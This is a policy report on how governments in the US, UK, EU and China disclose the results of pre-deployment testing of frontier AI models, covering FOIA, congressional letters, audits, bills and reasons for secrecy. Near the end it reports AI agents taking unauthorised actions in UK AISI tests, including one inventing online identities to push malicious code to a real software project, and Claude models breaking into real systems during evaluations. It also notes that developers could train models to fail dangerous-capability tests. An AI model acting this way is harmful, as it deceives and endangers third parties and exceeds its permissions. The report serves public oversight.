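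The reported moves of staff to the White House could affect access to records, because FOIA covers parts of the president's office that have authority of their own but not those that only advise him. In its complaint, Protect Democracy described both ONCD and OSTP as agencies under FOIA. ONCD proposed its own rules for handling requests in March 2026, in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026). If CAISI officials took their files to either office, the public could still request them.

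The same files would be much harder to get from the president's immediate staff. Their records fall under the Presidential Records Act, which allows no public requests until five years after the president leaves office. For Trump, that means 2034 if he serves his full term. It is less clear how the law applies to the new Super Intelligence Force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff. A court would probably ask whether the force makes decisions itself or only gives advice. The NSA, which has a leading role in classified testing, is subject to FOIA, but a 1959 law lets it withhold almost anything about its activities.

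### Five letters from Congress

Between June and October 2026, members of both parties sent the administration at least five letters about frontier AI, most of them partly about testing. The table shows what they asked about each of the five items. A dash means the letter has no request on that item. The last row is based on the senators' announced priorities.

| Letter | Model and version | Methods | Findings | Changes made | Requests declined |
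|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budd, published June 30 | – | Publish CAISI's research "to the extent possible" | The same request | – | – |
| Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner, Coons and Kelly, August 3 | – | Standards for judging risk; whether outside experts can take part | – | Legal authority for demanding changes, and how officials record them | – |
| Banks, August 5 | What information about unreleased models matters most | – | – | – | – |
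| Khanna, August 13 | – | Whether CAISI will test Chinese models for propaganda | Why officials blocked CAISI's reports | – | – |
| Cantwell and Rounds, October 13 | – | Better standards and more capacity for testing | – | – | – |

Senator Ted Budd wrote to the directors of ONCD and OSTP in a letter his office published as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that open findings help American companies and researchers who build their own tests, and he wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together. He set no deadline and did not ask for any particular report.

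Five Democratic senators came closest to asking about changes to models. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), they put nine questions to six officials, including the secretaries of state, commerce and the Treasury. The seventh was about "stipulated modifications" that officials had communicated to a developer "formally or informally", including under threat of export controls. The senators asked what legal authority officials had for these demands and how officials recorded them in keeping with FOIA and the Federal Records Act, which requires agencies to preserve records of their work.

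This question is useful because informal demands are the most likely to leave no record. But the senators asked about the authority and procedure, not for a list of the modifications, so an official could answer fully without naming any model that a developer had changed. The senators requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They were mainly worried that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models, a concern that Senator Mark Warner's office also stressed in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

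Reports that AI models used inside companies had broken into outside computer systems prompted Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, to write to the Treasury secretary about such models, which may never be released. His letter, in *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), suggests that any public list of pre-deployment tests could omit these models, because a company might not submit a model for testing until it plans a release. Banks asked for a staff briefing within 60 days but did not ask the government to publish anything.

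In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna asked the Commerce secretary for the specific justification for removing documents about the testing agreements and for blocking CAISI's reports. He set a deadline of September 1 for a reply. His other questions concerned Chinese models. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the head of the Super Intelligence Force and the director of OSTP. They called for more money and technical expertise for CAISI, and for qualified private testers to supplement the government's work, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

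None of these members asked how many changes CAISI had requested or how many developers had declined. All the deadlines had passed by early October, and no answer appears to be public, though officials may have replied privately, particularly to Banks.

### What Congress can compel

A member of Congress acting alone cannot force an agency to answer. FOIA's exemptions do not allow agencies to withhold information from Congress, but the Justice Department applies this rule only to committees, usually acting through their chairs, and treats other members much like the public. The minority party has a stronger option under a 1928 law, which lets seven members of the House oversight committee or five members of its Senate counterpart demand information from an agency. Administrations have resisted such demands, and the courts have not settled how far members can enforce them.

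Committees have more power. They can call officials to a hearing and ask them on the record how many American models CAISI tested in 2026. If officials refuse to provide documents, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand them over. The president may then claim executive privilege, which protects some communications within the executive branch. The Justice Department has not normally prosecuted officials who defied a subpoena because of such a claim, so the committee would have to bargain or sue. The House interviewed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, more than two years after subpoenaing him.

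Subpoenas to AI companies might work faster. OpenAI and Anthropic should have the findings that CAISI sent them and their own records of what they changed. The companies can't claim executive privilege themselves, though the White House might object on security grounds. The Senate can also ask a court to enforce a subpoena against a private company without relying on the Justice Department, which the law doesn't let it do against federal officials acting in their official capacity.

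*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in January 2027, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Some of the lawmakers who wrote the letters may therefore become committee chairs. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST, Warner on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Khanna on a House committee about China. As chairs, they could repeat their questions and follow up with subpoenas.

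Legislators may have priorities other than obtaining the withheld records. Lau and colleagues describe promised investigations into Nvidia, chip exports, data centres and surveillance, among other subjects. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders reportedly oppose one because they want to protect their own jurisdictions. A new cross-party caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen House members, but as an informal group it cannot issue subpoenas.

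The new majorities can investigate without the president's consent, but a law requiring publication would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. They could also attach conditions to CAISI's budget, though those would need the same approval.

### Government auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, could examine CAISI without publishing any dangerous test. It has a legal right to see agency records and can sue if an agency refuses, although the president or his budget director can block a suit over some sensitive documents. GAO must take on an evaluation when a committee responsible for the subject requests one. Budd, Banks, Khanna and the five Democratic senators did not request an audit in their letters.

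An auditor could select ten of CAISI's tests, read the reports to developers, and count the requests CAISI made, those developers answered and those they declined. The auditor could publish the totals and assess whether CAISI kept adequate records, but might leave out the companies' names, which would limit the report's value to users. The developers' internal files would be harder to obtain because GAO's main right of access is to the agency's records, and CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary.

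The Commerce Department also has an inspector general, who can investigate its offices and normally publishes reports. The president's office has none, so this scrutiny could weaken if control of CAISI passes to the White House, even if the records remain subject to FOIA.

### Briefings behind closed doors

Banks requested a staff briefing, and the five Democratic senators were willing to accept a classified annex. Both would be a check on the administration. Members with security clearances could learn if a developer had refused to repair a serious weakness, then question the officials, press the company or reconsider CAISI's funding. Officials are also less likely to exaggerate the effect of their testing if they know a committee can read the files.

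But a committee that learns in secret about a model's weakness can't warn the people who use the model. A hospital, for example, would keep running it unaware. Independent researchers could not point out flaws in the tests' design, and voters could not judge whether the committee had done enough. A senator who voted to cut CAISI's budget might be unable to explain why. Members also depend on officials to tell them what to ask about, since few have the time or training to read raw test results.

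Publication lets all these people check the government's account, but it may also reveal a flaw to attackers before the developer has repaired it. A committee can read the full record privately and publish what is safe to release. The House and Senate intelligence committees have procedures for releasing classified information over the president's objection, but these are slow, and using them in a dispute over a software filter would be extreme.

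### Questions and committees in Britain

Any member of either house of Parliament can put a written question to a minister, and the answer is made public. In October 2025 an MP asked the government to assess how mandatory pre-deployment testing would affect the risk to the public. Narayan replied that over 30 models had been tested, a figure the MP had not requested. He did not give the assessment, name any model or say whether any developer had changed one.

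Ministers can easily give such an answer when the question is about policy in general. An MP could instead ask how many models UK AISI tested before release in the past year, how many changes it requested, and how many of those changes the developers declined to make. These numbers would reveal no method of attack and need not identify a company. A minister could still refuse to give them because of cost, security or commercial confidentiality, but would have to refuse publicly. The MP could then ask why a total is sensitive when the government has already published one.

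Select committees, which examine the work of each department, can go further. They take evidence in public or private and can call for documents, although they usually rely on persuasion when a minister resists. In May 2024 the House of Commons science, innovation and technology committee said it was concerned by suggestions that UK AISI could not access some unreleased models. It recommended that the next government name any developers that had refused access and give their reasons. UK AISI still publishes no such list. The committee could ask again and, if officials objected, request the list in private first.

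Parliament also has its own auditor, the National Audit Office, which can inspect departments' records to judge whether they spend public money well. Its reports often lead to hearings before the Public Accounts Committee. The office could reasonably examine UK AISI's £66 million budget and check how often the testing led to fixes, but its role does not include questioning the government's choice to keep the arrangement voluntary.

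### British freedom of information requests

UK AISI is part of DSIT, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Parliament has exempted at least one new research body from the act, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, but it has not done this for UK AISI. Officials normally have 20 working days to answer a request. Several exemptions could apply to the institute's records:

| Exemption | Must officials weigh the public interest? | Records it might cover |
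|---|---|---|
| Information from or about the security services | Usually not | Findings supplied by GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
| National security | Yes | Working jailbreaks and methods of attack |
| International relations | Yes | Results that CAISI shared in confidence |
| Information given in confidence | Only indirectly, under the law of confidence | A developer's technical documents |
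| Commercial interests | Yes | Release dates and details of unreleased products |

The public-interest test is the main difference from the American law. Even if DSIT showed that naming a weak model would hurt the developer's sales, it would have to release the name if the benefit to the public were at least as great as the harm. A requester who loses can appeal to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and then to a tribunal. Officials may also refuse to confirm or deny that they have certain information, so a requester might not learn whether a test took place.

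UK AISI files its tests under code names, so a search for a product's name could miss them. A request should also describe the test and its likely dates. The act obliges officials to give requesters reasonable help, which ought to include searching under the code name. But a central government department can refuse a request that would cost more than £600, which the rules treat as 24 hours of staff time. A request for every message about a model could easily exceed that limit, but a request for UK AISI's final report to the developer and the developer's written reply probably would not.

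## What do AI laws and bills require governments to disclose?

Freedom of information law gives people access only to existing records, and only when someone asks for them. A law on AI testing could instead require officials to publish their results routinely. In Europe, China and the United States, the laws and bills mostly require developers rather than officials to publish. Officials learn more about models as a result, but they can usually decide how much of that information to make public.

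### The European Union's powers over models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has much stronger powers over AI developers than CAISI or UK AISI. It oversees general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

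The Commission would normally begin by asking for documents. If these don't show whether the developer has obeyed the rules, or if officials suspect a danger serious enough to affect the whole EU (a "systemic risk"), the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials may ask for the model's weights, its source code and any access that the company's own employees have. They can also order the company to switch off logs that would record what the testers did, a protection that UK AISI gets only by agreement.

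Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making a request, it can hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. A developer that fails to carry out a requested measure risks a fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

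These powers should produce a good record of what officials asked for and what the developer did. A formal request has a date, a legal basis and exact wording, which would make disputes like the one that followed the suspension of Claude Fable 5 less likely. In that case, officials and Anthropic gave different accounts of the same demand. An informal suggestion during the structured dialogue could still go largely unrecorded.

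However, these provisions don't require the Commission to publish the request, the developer's answer or the binding commitment. The AI Act does require it to publish a list of the general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, whereas US officials have not named the models covered by their own framework. But a model can be on the EU list because of its abilities or the computing power used to train it, even if the Commission has never tested it.

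The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, requires the Commission to publish its decisions to impose fines or make commitments binding. The AI Act has no equivalent requirement for decisions about AI developers. The Commission may still publish them, but at its own discretion.

### What the EU's confidentiality rules allow

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and everyone else who helps apply the Act, to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. Its purposes include protecting trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security. This rule would stop officials from publishing a company's source code or a detailed description of an unfixed flaw. Officials would find it harder to use the rule to withhold a statement such as "we tested this model in September and asked for a change to its safeguards", unless the statement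 revealed something sensitive.

The July regulation adds a detailed procedure for documents the Commission collects in proceedings that could end in a fine. If a developer marks its whole reply to a finding as confidential, the Commission can ask it to justify the claim for each passage, supply a redacted version and briefly describe everything it removed. If the developer doesn't do so, the Commission can treat the reply as if it contained no secrets. The Commission can also release a genuine secret if it finds "an overriding interest in its disclosure". It must first give the developer a week to object, and can then set a date for the release.

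This procedure is a workable way to separate sensitive information from information that is merely embarrassing, but it exists largely to help an accused company defend itself rather than to inform the public. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can read the unredacted file, but they may use it only for the case and may not pass it on. Even they cannot see the Commission's own correspondence and internal documents, unless officials need the material to prove a breach.

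The procedure also applies only once the Commission has opened proceedings. If officials found a weakness and the developer fixed it after one phone call, the Commission might never open proceedings. Outsiders could therefore see less evidence of the most successful tests than of others.

A refusal is more likely to become public, because the Commission might publish a decision to fine the developer, or the developer might challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which publishes its judgments. The July regulation also lets the Commission ask companies which parts of a decision they consider confidential, which would make sense before publication. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a small advantage over the rest of the public. If a complaint from one of them started the case, the Commission must hear that company's views before closing the proceedings.

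### What European developers must publish

The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used to train their models. They must give more revealing technical documentation to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, if it asks, and some documentation to companies that build on the models. According to the Commission's guidance, developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission about them, evaluate them and report serious incidents. These duties do not include publishing the full evaluations.

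The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document written by 13 independent experts. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. They also agree to publish a summary, with sensitive details removed, if the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks. The summary should describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms.

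Such a summary might describe how a model performed and which filters protect it. Under the code, the developer does not have to list the changes that officials requested or explain why it rejected any of them. The AI Office would have this information, but unless the office publishes it, the European public depends on the company's account, much as the American public does.

### State laws in America

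California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. In it, the developer must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer could mention a CAISI test here, but would not have to report CAISI's findings separately from its own. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe the kind of material it removed and why.

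The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives readers some reason to trust what developers report about government tests. It helps less with what developers leave out. A company that said "government experts tested this model" without mentioning a request it had declined might mislead people, but a court would have to decide whether the omission made the statement materially false or misleading.

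California's own officials have to report much less. No state body tests models. Developers send reports of serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Starting in 2027, that office must produce a yearly report that combines the incidents and removes names. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a Californian could learn that several serious incidents had occurred but not which models were involved. UK AISI's combined trends report has the same problem.

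New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, her office said that a new unit in the Department of Financial Services would assess large developers and issue annual reports. These could be more informative than California's if the unit names companies and describes their failings. However, the reports would cover how well companies manage risk rather than test their models, and the unit would have no role in the federal tests.

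Congress may override these state laws. A June blueprint from a leading AI developer proposed writing SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and then overriding the states' own rules (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from the same month, would have overridden for three years state laws aimed specifically at AI development, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. If Congress copied the developers' duties into federal law but not the state agencies' annual reports, governments would have to publish less, even though companies would have to publish about as much as before.

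### China's list of approved services

Under rules from 2023, China requires providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities before the public can use their services. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, writes that the Cyberspace Administration of China runs the filing registries and stresses that the system is closely tied to censorship and state supervision.

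Unlike the American and British governments, the Chinese authorities publish lists of AI services that have completed a government filing. The 2022 rules that set up algorithm filing require officials to announce completed filings, and since 2024 the Cyberspace Administration has also published lists of the generative AI services that have completed theirs. It counted 302 by the end of that year. Each entry gives the name of the model, the company, its region and the filing date, so users can check whether a service went through the process.

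Some of the testing methods are also public. A 2024 document from the national committee on cybersecurity standards tells providers to test a model on at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer. From these minimums, outsiders can roughly infer what approval means without seeing any results. Many of the questions concern political content, so a good score is weak evidence about whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

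China's lists name hundreds of models but don't reveal how officials tested them, the models' scores, the exact versions assessed or any changes that officials demanded. The lists include only services that completed the process, so they leave out any service whose developer never applied or withdrew after officials asked for changes.

### A permanent American testing centre

No law establishes CAISI, so the commerce secretary can change its leaders' duties by order. Several bills would establish it in law. The furthest advanced in summer 2026 was the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Obernolte and four colleagues introduced on June 18. Transformer reported that the House science committee took it up in the last week of June. Another House bill, H.R. 8516, would also establish the centre within NIST, according to the text posted by Bill Sponsor.

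The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a revised text of Obernolte's bill, would let CAISI's director publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". This clause, headed "optional publication", would make it harder for an official to argue that CAISI had no authority to publish, but it would not stop the White House from pressing the director to withhold evaluations.

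The clause also leaves unclear whether the director may publish pre-deployment tests done under agreements with developers. The bill lists setting up voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified evaluations as one of the director's duties, and evaluating American and foreign systems in general as another. The permission to publish mentions only the general evaluations. A pre-deployment test of an American model under an agreement might count as both, in which case the director could publish it, but a cautious lawyer could read the clause as excluding such tests. Another part of the bill sets review procedures for publications about any of the centre's evaluations, which suggests that the drafters expected some reports on tests under agreements.

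The confidentiality rule is much firmer. Anything a developer gave the director to help with the centre's work would be exempt from FOIA, and the director could publish it only with the developer's consent. Federal, state and local governments could not use it to regulate the developer's related activities.

This would affect the five items unevenly. The director could publish the findings CAISI's testers wrote, unless they included details that the company had supplied, and could probably also publish CAISI's request for a change. But the company's reply, whether it fixed the problem or decided not to, is information from the company, so the company could veto disclosure of its own refusal. CAISI might get around the rule by testing the public version after release and reporting that the weakness was still there. Readers would then learn that users faced the problem, but might not learn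 that the company had chosen to leave it.

Congress might not hear of the refusal either. The commerce secretary would have to send two committees an annual report on the centre's budget, goals, staffing and assessment of foreign competition, along with new AI capabilities that could affect national security. The report would not have to list tests, the changes that followed or the requests that developers declined, or mention any individual American model.

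The bill would increase disclosure in one respect, by requiring the centre to publish, within 180 days, a definition of the AI systems it covers that describes their characteristics and capabilities. Outsiders could then ask why a particular model had not been tested. Executive Order 14409, by contrast, uses a classified process in setting the threshold. The bill would also authorise $20 million a year, twice CAISI's regular appropriation for fiscal 2026, though it would expire after five years.

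### Recommendations from private assessors

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also sponsored the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would rely more on private assessors. They introduced it on July 23, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Large developers would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and hire auditors to check that they followed those plans. A new under secretary of commerce would license the assessors who examine the largest developers. The same official would receive incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

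The bill could create the kind of record that the present system lacks. According to an unofficial guide by PolicyRisk, the largest developers would undergo an assessment at least every six months and have 14 days to respond to it. The assessor would then have a week to comment on the response, and a report would reach the under secretary within 30 days. Anyone reading these documents could see what the assessor recommended, how the company responded and whether the assessor found the response good enough.

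Assessors would also have a strong reason to write down their recommendations. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair in its report, and that the developer had failed to make the repair. CAISI's staff face no such penalty if they make a suggestion on a call and it is never recorded.

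It is less certain how much of this the public would see. The bill provides for redactions, with written justifications, and for sending some reports to state attorneys general who choose to receive them. The only thing it clearly requires the government to publish is a review, at least every two years, of the thresholds that decide which developers and models the law covers. That review would not reveal how any model performed.

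The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, which would also have given CAISI $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. CAISI would have certified the auditors, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The draft would not have required developers to follow their auditors' recommendations, according to Transformer. Under such a system, a developer can lawfully leave a known weakness unfixed, so publishing the recommendation may be the only pressure on it to act.

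### Making the NSA's recommendations binding

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10 to go beyond voluntary testing. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to certain powerful models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days to check whether a model has dangerous cyber abilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take another 30 days if needed. A substantial change to a model would require a new review.

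A developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead anyway if the government missed its deadline. The recommendations would therefore be nearly binding, and there should be few cases to report of developers refusing them.

The public would still have good reasons to want the results. Suppose a company released a covered model after 60 days. The NSA might have found nothing, recommended ten changes that the company made, or run out of time before completing its review. Without a public notice, the public couldn't tell which of these had happened, and users might assume that the NSA had approved a model it never finished testing.

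Neither MeriTalk's account nor New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, which covered the bill when Gottheimer announced it in September, mentions a duty to report the test results to Congress or the public. If the final text includes no such duty, mandatory testing could leave the public knowing less than it does now, because the work would move from CAISI to the NSA, which can withhold far more under FOIA.

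Congress could add a reporting duty without exposing secrets. A separate bill from Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly, on protecting advanced AI systems from theft, would require the NSA to produce public, unclassified versions of its reports to Congress, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. Those reports would cover security guidance, not tests of particular models, but lawmakers could use the same wording for reports on tests. Carvao similarly argued that Congress should require public reporting on pre-release tests "at an appropriate level of abstraction" while protecting trade secrets.

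### Britain has no bill yet

Kanishka Narayan, by then the AI minister, said in evidence to Parliament on July 8, 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. He also defended the voluntary system, noting that UK AISI already had pre-release access to recent main models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported in August that the government had not committed to changing the voluntary system.

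After Narayan had given his evidence, supporters of a law could also cite an incident in UK AISI's own tests. In 122 runs between July 25 and 28, the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. UK AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, so ordinary users would not have had the same version of the model.

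eWeek points out that a testing law would have to specify whether testers examine only the underlying model or also an agent with passwords, tools and internet access.

Narayan's assurance about access also shows how little a minister currently has to disclose. He named three companies but did not tell Parliament which models they had submitted or what happened afterwards. A law that only required companies to hand over their models would not require the government to disclose either. Parliament would have to impose a separate reporting duty on the institute.

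### The legal position compared

The table covers systems in which a public body tests or reviews models, so it leaves out the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, which mainly rely on developers and private assessors. "Required" means officials must publish the information, "permitted" means the text expressly allows them to publish it, and "barred" means they must not. "Silent" means the text has no rule on publication, so officials may be free to publish unless another law or an agreement stops them.

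| Law, order or bill | Model and version | Methods | Findings | Changes made | Requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | List of systemic-risk models required; silent on which were tested | Silent; trade secrets barred | Silent; trade secrets barred | Silent; trade secrets barred | Silent; trade secrets barred |
| US Executive Order 14409, in force | Silent | Barred for the classified cyber tests | Silent | Silent | Silent |
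| China's filing rules, in force | Names of filed services required; silent on versions | Silent; general standards are public | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| United Kingdom, no testing law | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, revised bill | Permitted, but barred without consent if the developer supplied the details | Permitted | Permitted, except for details the developer supplied | Developer's account barred without its consent | Developer's reply barred without its consent |
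| American AI Security Act, bill | No duty reported | No duty reported | No duty reported | No duty reported | No duty reported |

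## Which reasons for secrecy hold, and for which kinds of information?

The existing laws and bills leave most decisions about publication to officials, so it matters a lot whether officials have good reasons for secrecy. The White House has given few in public. In August, an official told Axios that the government did not have to broadcast everything unclassified, which claimed a right to withhold the voluntary framework but gave no reason for withholding it. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that they took part in one.

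Other people have made better arguments for secrecy. Most of these hold for some of the five items and fail for the rest.

### Help for attackers

A good test of hacking ability includes realistic targets and a way to score each attempt, and someone building a malicious system could use both to measure its progress and train it further. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason some secrecy around the benchmark may be unavoidable.

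Findings can also help attackers, most obviously when they include a working jailbreak. In biology, even a general finding may be dangerous, because an amateur who asks a chatbot how to grow a pathogen usually can't tell whether the answer is right. If officials announced that a model's advice on a particular step was accurate, the amateur would no longer need to check it. Hackers need this help less because they can run the model's code to see whether it works.

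A columnist argued in Semafor's *View* that the framework's real use is to give the government early notice of what is coming, which could be valuable for both cyberattack and defence. This is a fair reason for the NSA to keep some findings secret, such as previously unknown flaws that a model found in common software during testing, but it doesn't justify hiding the name of a model that millions of people will be using a month later.

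In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) accepted that officials should withhold information that could help someone carry out an AI-powered cyberattack. But he wanted targeted restrictions, and saw no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one.

American officials have already accepted some of this risk when the developer is Chinese. In 2025 NIST published how often a common jailbreak worked on DeepSeek's R1-0528. Attackers could use that information, and DeepSeek could not fix the copies people had already downloaded. The government evidently thought that warning buyers justified the risk. It would be hard to argue that publishing the same kind of figure is too dangerous for a closed American model, since its developer can fix the model for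 everyone at once.

### Tests that developers could train for

If a test's questions become public, they can end up in the next model's training data. On an ordinary benchmark, the model then scores too high because it has seen the answers. On a test for dangerous abilities, the score could instead be too low, because a developer could train the model to refuse or fail those particular questions, making it look safer than it is. This is why UK AISI asks companies not to log its tests.

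Testers have good reason to withhold questions still in use, marking guides, and any transcripts that reproduce them, because publishing these could spoil the test. They could still publish the subjects, the number of questions, the time spent and a few sample questions, then release each full set once they have replaced it. Publishing the names of models and the changes developers made would not spoil a test.

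Keeping a test secret prevents outsiders from correcting its flaws. According to a proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, nobody with the right expertise can catch errors in the classified benchmarking. The proposal suggests that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres to assess the standards. Independent scientists could then examine the questions without revealing them to developers.

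### Trade secrets and share prices

Developers have an interest in keeping unreleased products secret, because a model's name, launch date and abilities show competitors what to expect, and a detailed test report may reveal how the model works. In March 2025 Google asked the American government to "avoid overbroad disclosure requirements", according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. Google was objecting to rules like those the EU was considering, but the same concern could apply to CAISI's reports. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes that developers should be free to black out trade secrets, and that outside evaluators should not reveal details such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

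Much of the commercial reason for secrecy no longer applies once the company launches the model and announces its name and abilities. Design details remain sensitive, but a competitor can't learn how to build anything from a jailbreak's success rate. A company's refusal to fix a flaw is embarrassing, but it isn't a trade secret.

Companies may still try to apply the category too broadly. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal law, would let developers redact their public reports to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. In a commentary on the proposal with the same title, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) found these categories broad enough to cover almost anything. She wanted companies to file an unredacted copy with a regulator and disputes to go to an adjudicator. Anthropic would have developers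 note the nature of each redaction and let evaluators say publicly whether it was appropriate.

Test results could also move share prices. Google and Microsoft are listed companies, and Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so news of a serious flaw just before a launch might cost shareholders a lot. But while the result stays secret, officials, company staff and perhaps some trusted partners know something that other investors don't. Testing bodies could avoid this by telling everyone at once, on a pre-announced schedule. The risk to share prices therefore justifies a short delay at most.

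### When "tested" sounds like "approved"

UK AISI and CAISI have warned readers not to treat their results as a verdict on safety, and the Semafor columnist thinks it unlikely that anyone will certify an AI model as safe. A hospital manager who reads "tested by the US government" may still assume that the model passed a test. Khan sees a related danger if CAISI develops its methods with the companies, because its reports could then lend the government's credibility to the industry's preferences.

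This is a good reason to explain results but a poor one for withholding them, because companies can advertise the test anyway. In early September Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra for the American review and called the process "productive", CBS News reported. Customers learned that a review had happened and that the company was pleased with it, but not what the reviewers found. The misunderstanding is most likely when the public sees only a model's name, so a list of tested models should at least include what each test covered. Reporting that a model still has an unfixed weakness would correct a false impression better than any disclaimer.

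Londoño argues that reassurance is the main purpose of testing, and that evaluators should tell the public whether a developer's safety claims are sound. That may be too much to ask of testers who have only a few weeks and look at only a few dangers. But he is right that a verdict can't reassure the public if it is kept secret.

### Would developers stop cooperating?

The most serious practical objection to disclosure is that a developer can leave a voluntary scheme that embarrasses it. The government would then know less about the models, and users might lose the fixes that developers now make after private criticism. No official gives this as the reason for CAISI's halt in the press accounts. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act may reflect the same concern, since it would let developers veto publication of anything they had supplied.

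So far, publication has not visibly caused any developer to withdraw from testing. Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with both institutes after the joint reports of 2024, and three more developers have since signed agreements with CAISI. OpenAI also urged officials to preserve CAISI's power, according to the Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. But OpenAI may have preferred familiar civilian testers to the NSA, so its support doesn't prove that it liked having the results published.

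UK AISI provided a harder case in the summer of 2026, when it named Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the models behind the unauthorised actions in its July tests. GitHub, a website where programmers share software, confirmed that the activity broke its rules (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The institute's own test settings were partly to blame, but few companies would welcome such a report. About a month later, Altman said that working closely with the safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important. OpenAI then published UK AISI's unflattering results on Astra in its system card.

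Britain also has much less power than the American government to keep American companies in its scheme. Campus Technology lists procurement, research funding, classified deployments and export controls among the American government's means of pressure. Three leading developers still gave UK AISI early access, as Narayan told Parliament in July 2026, even though it publishes more about their models than the American government does.

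Anthropic interrupted outside cyber testing that summer after three Claude models broke into real computer systems during evaluations. It has since resumed the testing with new controls, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. The problem was a misconfigured test environment run by a third party, so the episode is little evidence of how publicity affects government testing.

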